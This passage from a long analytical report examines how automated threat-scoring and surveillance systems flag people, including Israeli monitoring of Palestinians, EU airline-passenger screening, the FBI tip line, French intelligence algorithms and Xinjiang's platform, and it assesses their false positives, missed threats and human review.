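A search of social media cannot find an attacker who leaves no trace there. In April 2017, a man in his fifties with a history of mental illness stabbed a British student to death in Jerusalem. He had posted nothing on Facebook about the attack, and his family had cut him off, so warning his relatives would not have helped either. The Jewish Press called him an exception.

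By spring 2022, attackers who left no online trail were no longer an exception. That spring, West Bank Palestinians and Arab citizens of Israel inspired by Islamic State carried out a series of attacks in Israel. They had no guidance from any organisation and left no "social media trails", according to *‘Lone-wolf’ Terrorist Attacks in Israel Create New Challenges for Intelligence* (2022), a commentary by the British defence think tank RUSI. The commentary argues that the tools Israel had developed some years earlier worked against lone attackers who left such a trail, and that warning is much harder without one.

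Some attackers may have learned to keep quiet because the Facebook arrests were well known. Hiran Jaradat, whose brother had been shot dead by soldiers, told Haaretz after his own arrest that he would keep posting but be more careful. If potential attackers also become more careful, the search loses the signal it relies on, while people with nothing to hide keep posting.

### The wrong people

The best-documented mistake was an arrest based on a mistranslated Facebook post. On 15 October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer and wished everyone good morning. Facebook's automatic translation rendered this as "hurt them" (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). The two phrases differ by one letter in colloquial Arabic. Because attackers had used bulldozers before, police assumed that he was planning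 an attack and arrested him. No officer who could read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest. The police confirmed the mistake and released him after questioning.

Magid does not mention a threat score, so the case is evidence of careless checking, not of a faulty prediction. But a search that relies on words also depends on accurate translation. Yonatan Mendel, a scholar of Arabic, told Haaretz that Israeli translators regularly give Palestinian posts a more threatening meaning than they have. "Shahid", usually translated as "martyr", can refer to anyone who dies as a victim, including someone who has a heart attack at a checkpoint. Zariqat said her interrogator had worried about a form of this word.

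Guy Caspi, whose company Fifth Dimension sold prediction software to Israeli security agencies, told Haaretz that clients choose how many mistakes to accept and that intelligence organisations "don't care about 2 or 3 percent of false positives". If he meant the false-positive rate, a search of 100,000 young Palestinians would wrongly flag 2,000 to 3,000 of them. Caspi added that people at the agencies, not the software, decide what to do about a flag.

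Palestinians objected to the profiling itself as well as its errors. Ashrawi called it "horrific" and said it violated the rights to privacy and due process by using posts to prove people's guilt in advance. Itamar Mann, an Israeli legal scholar, pointed out that the military courts that try West Bank Palestinians do not protect free speech as courts inside Israel do. The officer at the briefing said nobody had used the system to find Jewish attackers, though a foundation affiliated with the Israeli Labor Party counted 175,000 online calls for violence in Hebrew in a year, half of them against Arabs.

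Erdan replied that judges must approve every arrest and be convinced that the suspect is dangerous, and his office said that police quickly release anyone arrested by mistake. That was true of the construction worker but is harder to reconcile with Zariqat's eight months. The army told Haaretz that it issues detention orders only after a careful examination and that courts review them. It also said the article was inaccurate and took the briefing out of context, but did not respond when asked for examples.

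### From Facebook posts to phone calls

Sariel became head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, in 2021. By then the unit was collecting far more than public posts. A system called "noisy message" collected Palestinians' text messages and rated how dangerous each one was, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian. The investigation does not explain how the system produced the ratings or what score led to action, and its account of the system relies on unnamed sources.

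The evidence for the mass storage of phone calls is firmer. Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Microsoft's Azure cloud service let it store the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Microsoft at first said it had not known of any such surveillance, and the army denied that the company stored or processed its data. According to Bet Levi (2025), in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, Microsoft concluded in September 2025, after an internal review, that the unit had breached its terms by using Azure to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' calls, and it cut off the services involved.

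Officers give different accounts of how the archive is used. Several told +972 Magazine that it had saved Israeli lives, for instance when the system picked up someone saying he wanted to become a martyr. Another, who had recently served in the West Bank, said officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason. Both accounts can be true, since an archive of everyone's calls will contain real threats and something compromising about almost anyone.

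A language model makes such an archive much easier to search. In March 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was training one on intercepted conversations (+972 Magazine, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*). Commercial models had handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so the unit collected about 100 billion words of its own, partly from the calls of people not suspected of anything. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that the team had initially hoped software agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be". The model was still in training in late 2024, and the journalists could not find out whether the army had begun to use it.

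The army was already using smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source said it had also used such models to predict who might throw stones during raids. Commanders who know no Arabic can now read the intercepts and choose suspects from a growing list in every town.

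According to these sources, arrests have become much more frequent as a result. They worried more about the number of arrests than about the accuracy of the models. One said that a division commander may simply want a hundred arrests a month in his area. With a quota like that, the commander effectively sets the threshold by how many people he wants to arrest, however dangerous they are. If there are ten serious suspects in a given month, the other 90 arrests will come from further down the list. Several sources added that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, so a weak flag may never be tested in court.

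These accounts are anonymous and include no arrest figures, so nobody outside the army can tell how common such quotas are. The army replied that professionals lead a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. It told The Jerusalem Post that it could not give details of its methods, including how it processes information.

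## How are air travellers scored, and how often are the flags right?

The PNR Directive, a 2016 law on using airline bookings against terrorism and serious crime, requires EU countries to count the air passengers their software flags. No such count is public for Israel's search for lone attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews the directive's first two years, gives figures for 2018 and 2019.

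### What a passenger name record holds

A passenger name record, or PNR, is the information an airline has about a booking. It can include travel dates, the route, contact details, the travel agent, the method of payment, the seat number and baggage details. Passengers supply most of it, and airlines do not have to verify it. Separate data, called advance passenger information, usually comes from the machine-readable part of the passport and includes the date of birth. Airlines generally collect it only where the law requires them to.

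Airlines send each PNR 24 to 48 hours before departure to a Passenger Information Unit, an office every participating country has set up for this purpose. The unit's software then checks every passenger in two ways.

List matching compares the booking with databases of wanted people, suspects and stolen documents, such as the Schengen Information System (SIS), which European police and border guards share. List matching can find only people or documents that some authority has already listed.

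The other check searches for patterns using rules that officials write in advance, which the Directive calls "pre-determined criteria". Besides last-minute cash payments, a rule might flag luggage that does not suit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose. Staff can test a new rule on old bookings before they use it. In 2020 some countries had only just begun to use such rules.

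Neither check has to produce a threat score, and neither can find an attacker who does not fly.

### What happens to a million passengers

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of the passengers whose data the countries had collected. Staff reviewed the flags by hand and passed on 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the police or another authority. In 2018 the software flagged 0.25 per cent and staff passed on 0.04 per cent.

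| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped after human review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Share of flags dropped | 84% | 81% |

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) relied on this review when it ruled on the Directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The court stated that at least five out of six people flagged in those years were incorrect matches. By the Commission's percentages, the share was slightly above five in six for 2018 and slightly below it for 2019.

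Staff drop some flags for reasons other than error, so "incorrect" is also too strong a word. One country told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because it lacked the details to confirm who the passenger was. Some of those passengers may have been the people on the list. Staff may also have to drop a match with the right person if the offence is too minor for the Directive, since the SIS covers a wider range of crimes. Five in six flags therefore went no further, but a smaller share may have been wrong.

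Some of the flags that staff passed on may also be wrong, because passing one on means only that an official thought the passenger deserved a closer look. In some countries the police and other authorities rarely tell the Passenger Information Unit what they found, citing confidentiality, data protection and long investigations. Without this feedback, the unit cannot work out its precision or tell which rules to drop.

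The percentages also combine terrorism with drug trafficking, fraud and other serious crimes, which are far more common. Suppose that one passenger in a million is planning an attack, and that both the software and the human reviewer flag that person. At the 2019 rates, the software would flag 5,900 of those million passengers and 1,100 would remain flagged after review, only one of whom would be planning an attack.

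That may be acceptable if the next step is a brief check. When staff drop a flag, the effect on the passenger is that an official has read the booking. If each review took ten minutes, the 5,900 flags would take about 980 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. The 1,100 passengers whose details go to the authorities may face questions or a search at the airport, which is more intrusive but much less serious than detention.

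The Commission warned that countries compiled their statistics differently and that some covered many more flights than others. They also searched different lists. Some did not use the SIS at all, some searched only certain types of alert, and others searched every type and left staff to sort out the results. The average may therefore not describe any country well. It also does not show how many dangerous passengers the software missed.

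### Why so many flags fail

A missing date of birth is one of the main causes of false matches. If a booking contains only a common name, staff may be unable to tell the passenger from a wanted person with the same name. An exact match in the Schengen Information System (SIS) requires a date of birth, but airlines often do not collect one for flights within Europe. In some countries, up to half of all reservations go through travel agents and tour operators, who often give the airline little more than a name because they fear the airline will approach their customers directly.

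Small errors can also make a record unreadable to the software, such as when a booking system attaches "Mr" to a surname or puts an email address in the payment field. Most of the officials who work with PNR want airlines to collect passport data on flights within the EU as well. That would prevent many false matches, but it would also require more data about every passenger.

A date of birth does not make a badly written rule more accurate. The published figures do not separate list matches from rule matches, so they cannot show which check produces more false alarms. National authorities told the Commission that it was hard to say which check was more useful, and that combining them often worked best.

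The evidence of success consists mainly of cases that those authorities chose. In one, a rule based on earlier arrests picked out an unknown passenger carrying 4 kilograms of heroin. In another, a rule flagged a passenger as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that this person belonged to a violent extremist organisation. These cases show that rules can find people who are on no list, but not how many harmless passengers matched the same rules. Statewatch (2020), a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, called the range of evidence in the review "rather paltry".

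### The 2022 ruling

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the Directive itself respected fundamental rights. The CJEU found that the Directive created a "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance regime, but upheld it by interpreting many of its provisions narrowly.

The judges accepted that false positives and missed cases limited the system's value. They did not think this made it unsuitable, because the software had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. But they held that, with so many false positives, its suitability depends essentially on whether the human review works properly.

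Staff must individually review every match. They may pass it on only if they find grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and they must withhold it if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory. Each country must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria, and the unit must document its work. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's. Automation bias could weaken this safeguard.

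The judges concluded that the Directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights. They added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged someone, a reviewer has no basis for checking the result, and the passenger cannot challenge it effectively in court, for example by arguing that it was discriminatory.

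It is less clear whether the ruling bans a model that learns from old cases and then stays fixed. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, also describes the restriction as applying to systems that can change themselves. A random forest like SKYNET's does not change after training unless someone retrains it, so a government could argue that the model's criteria are fixed in advance. But it may contain hundreds of decision trees, and a reviewer could find it as hard to explain as a system that keeps learning. The judges' concern about opacity therefore applies to such a model even if their definition does not cover it.

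**Fair criteria.** Rules must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones. An unusually cheap fare might explain a strange route. Rules may not use characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, and a neutrally worded rule is also unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Officials can instead look at how people prepare for and make their journeys. It may be hard to tell in practice whether such a rule is lawful, because a rule about one route can mostly affect the community that uses it to visit relatives. Countries must also review their rules regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives, which is difficult without feedback from the police.

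Passengers must be able to challenge the result, so they must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a case does go to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk, an exception that could matter a great deal in terrorism cases.

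The judgment also allows the software to compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert, so a unit cannot check every passenger against an intelligence service's general files. The crime must also have at least an indirect link to air travel.

*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that the court left the law unrecognisable, because some of the new limits have no basis in its text. It also objects that the court still upheld indiscriminate surveillance. Both criticisms have force. The ruling makes the checks on each flag much stricter, but the software still screens everyone who flies into or out of the EU.

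### What countries have changed since

The ruling had its most immediate effect on flights within the EU. Nearly every participating country had told the Commission that it collected data on these flights. The CJEU held that a country may collect data on all of them only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The decision to do so must be temporary and open to review by a court or independent body. Without such a threat, the country must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify the choice.

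Governments looked for ways to keep wider coverage. The Council presidency, which chairs meetings of EU governments, saw "strong operational reasons" for continuing, according to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*. A paper from the Council of the EU discussed a "filter", which would compare passengers on all flights within the EU with alerts that require specific action and remove the false positives. The filter could reduce the amount of data that units use afterwards, but the software would still have to check every passenger first.

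In November 2022 members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get round the judgment. The Commission replied that governments wanted to comply, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, issued further guidance in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The board saw an urgent need to amend national laws, according to *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), a notice from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. At least some countries had therefore still not brought their laws into line almost three years after the ruling.

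### Lists, rules and redress in the United States

The Automated Targeting System, which flagged al-Banna in 2003, also combines list matching with rules based on past investigations. American figures are less useful for judging precision. GAO reported in 2017 that the border agency's programmes had identified and stopped about 22,000 high-risk air travellers before departure in the 2015 financial year, but that the agency had not evaluated how well the programmes worked as a whole. Without the number of people whom officers flagged and then cleared, it is impossible to tell from the 22,000 figure how often the flags were right.

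The terrorist watchlist can lead to two kinds of error. The software may mistakenly match a traveller to someone on the list, or officials may have put the traveller on the list for a bad reason. Since 2007 travellers have been able to complain to DHS TRIP, an office of the Department of Homeland Security. It can issue a redress number, which travellers add to future bookings so the software can distinguish them from listed people with similar names.

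That remedy does little for someone who really is on the watchlist. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process for the No Fly List, which is part of the watchlist, was unconstitutional. The government now tells American citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List if they complain after being refused boarding, and it may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. It generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is on the wider watchlist. Someone who is repeatedly stopped for extra questioning may therefore never learn whether the cause is a listing, a rule or chance.

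Under its Quiet Skies programme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used travel rules to select passengers who were not on the watchlist, gave them extra screening and sometimes sent air marshals to watch them in flight. The marshals noted details such as whether a passenger slept on the plane or sweated heavily. The Boston Globe revealed the programme in July 2018 and soon reported that TSA officials had told congressional staff that marshals had monitored about 5,000 Americans since March and that none had merited further scrutiny. If one in a thousand had been a genuine concern, the marshals should have found about five, though they could have missed someone who behaved normally.

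In November 2020 the department's inspector general found that the TSA had not planned or managed Quiet Skies properly. The TSA lacked adequate goals and measures to show whether the programme was effective, and it did not always follow its own guidance. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, ended Quiet Skies, saying that it cost about $200 million a year and had not stopped a single attack. She also accused the previous administration of using it against political opponents. The lack of a foiled attack is weak evidence that the programme failed, because even an accurate programme might go years without an attacker to flag. The inspector general's criticism is stronger, because the TSA had run the programme for years without collecting the evidence to justify it. The TSA's other passenger checks continued after Quiet Skies ended.

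### ETIAS has yet to start

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply similar methods to visitors who need no visa, such as British and American tourists. They will have to apply online for permission to travel and pay €20. The software will compare their answers with police and border databases and with a set of screening rules.

Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, these rules can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, level of education and type of job. Most of these describe who the applicants are and where they live, whereas rules for airline bookings (PNR) can be based on how people travel. The regulation forbids rules based solely on age or sex, or based on characteristics such as race or religion. But nationality and city of residence can correlate closely with ethnic origin, so the risk of indirect discrimination that the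 CJEU identified applies here too. An official must assess any application that matches a rule and may not automatically refuse it because of the match.

Nobody yet knows how many harmless applicants the ETIAS rules will flag, because the launch has slipped repeatedly. In July 2026, *EU delays ETIAS 'visa' system, again* (Klurman, 2026) reported a delay until 2027. By August the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely because of technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, its new border database, according to *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026). In mid-October the application site was still closed and the EU had announced no new date, and Rowland (2026) thought a start before the end of the year unlikely in *ETIAS*.

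## Which decisions does the software make without a person?

EU staff read every airline booking that the software flags, and the FBI maintains that a person assesses every tip. Both statements may well be true, but the software still decides a good deal because staff mostly see what it has already selected.

### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who study how people work with machines, argued in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* that few systems are simply automated or manual. They divided the work into four stages and asked how much of each the machine does. Applied to threat scoring, and with simpler names, the stages are:

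- gathering, which means collecting records and joining those that belong together
- analysing, which turns the records into a score or a match
- selecting, which settles who or what gets attention
- acting, such as questioning, searching or arresting someone

Each stage has its own level of automation, from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything without human input. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead unless the person objects. An official is present at both levels, but if the official does nothing, the computer acts only at level 6.

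Asking what happens at each stage if nobody intervenes therefore helps show which decisions the software makes. The Automated Targeting System flagged al-Banna at O'Hare, but it did not refuse him entry, because he would have entered the country if the officer had ignored the flag.

### Decisions not to flag

Although a person usually sees the software's flags, often nobody sees its decisions not to flag, because there is no alert or file to review.

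Suppose an agency receives 100,000 social media posts, 10 of which contain a real threat. Its software forwards the 2,000 posts with the highest scores, including 9 of the 10. Staff read all 2,000 and overrule the software on 1,991 of them. But they never see the other 98,000 posts, so they can't correct the software's decision to leave out the tenth threat.

Misses of this kind are also hard to measure. Staff could read a random sample of the posts the software held back, but a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including the missed threat. They would have to read 49,000 for an even chance. If the agency later retrains the software on its staff's decisions, the missed post will be absent from the training data or count as harmless, and the software will go on missing posts like it.

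The threshold can still be useful. If staff had time for only 2,000 posts and picked them at random, they would find on average 0.2 of the 10 threats, compared with 9 using the software. When an agency can't read everything, a score may be the best way to choose what to leave unread. But the agency should acknowledge that the software makes that choice, and look for missed threats as carefully as for false alarms.

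### The FBI's tip line

The FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia receives 4,000 to 5,000 calls and emails a day, according to MeriTalk. A model officially named "Complaint lead value probability" scores them. It went into service in September 2019, according to the Department of Justice's 2023 inventory.

The model learned from the past decisions of the people who review tips, which gives it much more data than SKYNET had. The FBI's reviewers produce thousands of labelled examples a day, while SKYNET's analysts had seven couriers to learn from. But the labels record what a reviewer did with a tip, such as referring it to another agency, not whether the threat was real. If reviewers used to dismiss vague worries from relatives, the model will probably rank those low. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told FedScoop that the public needs to know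 that the tool does not keep moving tips about "certain types of people" to the front of the line.

The effect of a low score depends on how the message arrived. For calls and online tips, the score sets the order in which people read them. Social media posts sent to the FBI go forward for review only if they score above a threshold, so nobody reads the rest.

Jacqueline Maguire, then the FBI's chief AI officer, said in October 2024 that "we continue to have a human assess every tip". Her statement is consistent with the threshold if a post counts as a tip only after it enters the system. Under that definition, the software decides which posts become tips, and a person assesses each tip.

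Even a queue can work like a threshold if staff fall behind. Suppose 4,500 tips arrive each day and examiners can read 4,300. They start with the highest scores and leave the other 200 unread. Thousands of the next day's tips have higher scores, so the same 200 wait again. Unless somebody moves old tips up the queue or fewer tips arrive, the FBI may never read them. Waiting times for low-scoring tips would show whether this happens.

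According to the department's inventory, a person reviews all the results from another FBI tool, which finds objects in images and videos, and the bureau takes no action automatically based on the algorithm alone. The inventory's entry for tip scoring doesn't include a similar statement. This is only weak evidence that the two tools are used differently in practice, because the entries are brief and another version of the inventory does mention a queue for human review.

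The 2019 email about two tips that the new procedure would have closed is the most direct evidence of how the score might affect a tip already in the system. Its author expected the algorithm to save work because staff would not have to "do multiple reviews on junk tips". A low score may have replaced a second or third reading rather than the first, so that a person still saw each tip once. This is unclear from the email because the FBI blacked out the words that describe how staff had marked the two tips. The email does show that people inside the bureau expected misses. The author called the test sample very small and wrote that there would "undoubtedly be cases like this once this goes live".

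The FBI also uses software to catch people's mistakes. Cynthia Kaiser of the bureau's cyber division said in FedScoop's *FBI’s AI work includes ‘Shark Tank’-style idea exploration, tip line use case* (2024) that language software rechecks call summaries and online tips for anything the person who took them missed. Maguire added that analysts can use AI to find tips that staff handled differently from similar ones. If a reviewer closes a report of a threat to a school but colleagues referred ten others like it, the closed report can get a second look. These checks guard against tired or careless reviewers, but they cover only tips inside the system, not posts that fell below the threshold.

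### What changed by 2026

By May 2026 the FBI had automated more of the work that comes before threat scoring. In a statement quoted by the Washington Examiner, FBI director Kash Patel wrote that software now transcribes calls, drafts a summary of the threat and compares it with other open cases.

The earlier scores also relied on call summaries. If software writes the summary as well, one error can affect both the tip's rank and the text the examiner reads. Suppose a mother reports that her son has been talking about his school and has just bought a rifle, and the summary leaves out the rifle. The tip will probably score low, and the examiner who opens it will find a summary that seems to justify the low score. The examiner could catch the mistake by listening to the recording, but would see nothing on the screen that gave a reason to.

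Patel credits these tools with preventing two school attacks. "We stopped a school massacre in North Carolina because we got a tip," he said in an interview, adding that the bureau had triaged it with AI. He said the tip in the second case, in New York, came from private companies building AI systems for the bureau, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel credits AI with stopping attacks*. He gave no names, dates or court records for either case in these remarks.

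In both cases somebody had already sent in a warning, so the scoring could at most have sped up the response. To measure any gain, we would need to know how long each tip would have waited without a score. An examiner would probably notice a caller who names a school and a gunman under any procedure, but might not notice a vague remark among thousands of others.

The Washington Examiner also reports Patel's broader argument that people could never get through all the tips without AI. This is doubtful for calls and emails. If 4,500 tips a day took ten minutes each, the work would take 750 hours a day, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a large staff, but a feasible one for a national tip line. The argument is stronger for social media posts, which the Justice Department describes as too numerous to forward in full.

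He was wrong to write that AI "had no role at the Bureau" when he arrived in 2025, because the FBI had by then been using tip scores for more than five years. He may well have expanded the technology a great deal. In October 2026, he put the number of AI uses at the FBI at more than 140 (Casiano, 2026, *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries*). Neither that count nor the two school cases can show how many tips the software ranked correctly.

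### France's anonymous alerts

France allows software to search the communications data of people whom nobody suspects, but officials must decide whether to identify anyone it flags. Parliament introduced the method, known in France as "the algorithm", in 2015 as an experiment against terrorism and made it permanent in 2021.

Jourda (2026), in *Avis*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, sets out the procedure. It has five main steps:

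1. One of six specialised intelligence services asks to search for a pattern of behaviour that might indicate a threat.
2. The prime minister authorises the search for two months, after an opinion from the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees surveillance. Renewals last four months.
3. A separate government body, the GIC, runs the software on connection data from telecoms networks, which cover the circumstances of a communication but not its content. The intelligence services cannot see these data.
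4. If some of the data match the pattern, the software raises an alert without revealing whose they are.
5. The service must ask for a second authorisation to learn the identity behind that alert. The prime minister again decides after hearing from the CNCTR.

If nobody acts on an alert, the person stays anonymous. This default is a much stronger safeguard than a rule that an analyst should look at a flag, because an analyst who reads the file learns who is in it. The second authorisation also protects against a faulty program. If an algorithm suddenly produced 10,000 alerts, officials could notice the number before any service received the names.

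The services have sixty days to use the data they obtain and must then destroy them. The GIC must immediately destroy data that cause no alert. That rule protects almost everyone whose communications the software analyses, but if the software misses an attacker, investigators cannot go back to the data to find out why. As with the FBI's threshold, no person is involved in the French system's decisions not to flag, and the system then erases the evidence needed to check them. Engineers could still test an algorithm on data from old cases, but it might fit those attackers and miss different ones.

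Parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), examined the settings of some of these programs. It found that eight algorithms had gone into service since 2017 and six were still running in May 2026. Two of the eight started in 2025, and the committee expected more in 2026. Each takes about eighteen months to design, with the CNCTR involved from the start.

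The committee rejects the nickname "black box". It says the programs apply fixed instructions based on the services' experience, which would make them closer to the written rules for airline bookings than to SKYNET's random forest. It calls them an aid to human decisions and denies that they are mass surveillance, because they do not build a lasting database on the population or reveal what large numbers of identifiable people do. The CNCTR has reached the same conclusion, though it also calls the method an exception to the principle that surveillance should target individuals.

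Both descriptions are fair for the later stages. But at the gathering and analysing stages, the software examines the data of everyone on the network it searches, and no person decides whose data to include. Whether that is mass surveillance depends on whether a machine's search counts as surveillance before anyone learns a name.

The results are mixed, and some algorithms have not produced what the services hoped for. The committee thinks it is too early for a final verdict because the programs take time to adjust. The first program started nine years ago, so waiting is harder to justify for the oldest programs than for those launched in 2025. The committee did not publish how many alerts the algorithms produced or how many people they identified, so outsiders cannot work out how precise they are.

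### The 2025 ruling on web addresses

The intelligence services blamed the limited results partly on the data. Most communication now runs over the internet, and records of ordinary phone calls reveal less and less. In 2021 Parliament therefore let the algorithms use full web addresses. These can reveal much more than connection records, since the address of a search results page often contains the search terms.

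On 12 June 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the existing permission for the algorithms to use web addresses. It was examining a law on drug trafficking that would have extended the algorithms to organised crime, and it rejected that extension for the same reason. The Council objected that the software could systematically analyse, on a large scale, data that might disclose the content of messages or the pages people read. The law did not limit which kinds of web address the software could use.

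The Council did not forbid such searches permanently. According to its official commentary, Parliament itself must define more precisely which data the software may read, and cannot rely on human supervision by the CNCTR to make up for a vague law.

The government responded in April 2026 with a bill that would allow three kinds of address:

- those that lead to material about the threat, such as a terrorist group's website
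- those that lead to resources which there is serious reason to think people use for the threat, such as searches for revealing keywords
- those whose technical form points to a specific threat, such as a known method of cyberattack

The second category could still cover many harmless people, because students, journalists and worried parents also search for revealing keywords. The bill would again allow the algorithms to be used against serious organised crime, until July 2029.

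The bill would also change what happens if the CNCTR gives no opinion. Under the older rules, the commission has 72 hours to give its opinion on a new algorithm. After that, the law treats the opinion as given, and the prime minister can go ahead. The bill would allow 30 days, or 45 if the algorithm uses web addresses, and without an opinion the search could not go ahead until France's highest administrative court had ruled. On the ten-level scale, the old default resembles level 6 and the new one level 5, although here an official acts rather than a computer. Jourda plays down the practical effect because the CNCTR already takes longer than 72 hours over algorithms and helps to design them.

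If the CNCTR did not respond to a renewal request in time, it would still be treated as having given an opinion. The government had proposed a 72-hour deadline for renewals, but the Senate committee wanted seven days. A short deadline could matter because the commission had 22 staff in 2025 and has handled an average of more than 80,000 surveillance requests of all kinds a year since it began work (CNCTR, 2025).

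These are the terms of the bill as the Senate committee considered it in May 2026. The wider bill, which mainly concerns military spending, became law as *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), ten days after the Constitutional Council ruled on it. Both Parliament and the Council had the power to change the article on algorithms before the bill became law.

### From flag to detention in Xinjiang

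In Xinjiang, a region with millions of Uyghurs and other Muslims, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to flag suspicious people. A flag could lead to detention within days. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials used to send information to the platform and receive tasks from it.

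Many of the triggers were lawful and ordinary. The platform could pick out people who used a phone registered to somebody else, left their home area without permission or used an unusual amount of electricity. It also checked for certain internet tools, including virtual private networks, which hide what a person does online, and WhatsApp.

For electricity, the app sent an official to ask for an explanation. The official chose from a list of reasons, such as new appliances or building work, and recorded whether the police should investigate further. Human Rights Watch thought that much of the platform ran on simple rules like this. For example, an official had to investigate if the person driving a car was not its registered owner. Such a rule does not estimate how likely the driver is to be a terrorist, and a government can apply it to millions of people without advanced software.

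Leaked government bulletins show how often flags led to detention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published them in November 2019 as part of the China Cables. One covers southern Xinjiang in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the platform as suspicious | 24,412 | 100% |
| Sent to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
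| Placed in criminal detention | 706 | 3% |

The authorities in Xinjiang detained about two-thirds of the people the platform flagged, while European staff dropped more than four in five of the flags on air passengers. The high detention rate in Xinjiang doesn't show that the platform was accurate, because terrorists are so rare that a search of this kind could hardly have found 16,000 of them in part of one region in a week. The authorities also sent most of the detainees to the camps without a trial that might have tested the suspicion.

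Officials checked the names, so the software alone did not detain anyone. Much of the harm came from the rule they followed when a check was inconclusive. Another bulletin, about people who used Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones, instructed officials to investigate the users one by one and send those they could not clear to the camps. A lack of evidence either way therefore led to detention, whereas an official at an EU airport would release the traveller.

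The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The consortium had experts examine the documents, and a later list of detainees from Aksu prefecture, which came from a separate leak, fits the pattern the documents describe. The list gives reasons for individual cases, including the same kinds of everyday behaviour, such as repeatedly switching off a phone. Because everyone on the list was a detainee, it cannot show what share of flags led to detention.

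Some actions happened without an official's decision. Human Rights Watch interviewed a man whom the police had released from detention. When he later walked into a shopping centre, an alarm went off and officers took him to a police station. He protested that the authorities had already found him innocent, and the police advised him to stay away from public places. His record set off the alarm wherever the system checked him, so no official had to decide that day to restrict his movements.

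The table shows who does the work at each stage in the American, French and Chinese systems, and what happens to people or messages the software does not pick out.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Selecting | Acting | If there is no flag or a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI calls and online tips | The public sends tips, and software transcribes calls | Software summarises calls and scores every tip | Software sets the order, and examiners assess the tips | People | The tip waits longer |
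| Social media posts sent to the FBI | Posts arrive from outside the bureau | Software scores them | Software holds back posts below the threshold | People | The post does not go forward for review |
| French algorithms | Software takes connection data from networks | Software looks for a set pattern | Software raises an anonymous alert, and the prime minister decides whether to reveal the name | People | Immediate destruction of the data |
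| Xinjiang platform | Sensors, databases and officials supply data | Software applies rules, many of them simple | Software sends out names, and officials check them | Officials detain people, but alarms at checkpoints are automatic | Officials can still report the person themselves |

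## Does human review change what the software decides?

Six Israeli intelligence officers said that software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often accepted its choices after a check lasting seconds. Their account appeared in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call. Israel's army denies most of it and maintains that a person approves every strike in Gaza.

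### What the officers described

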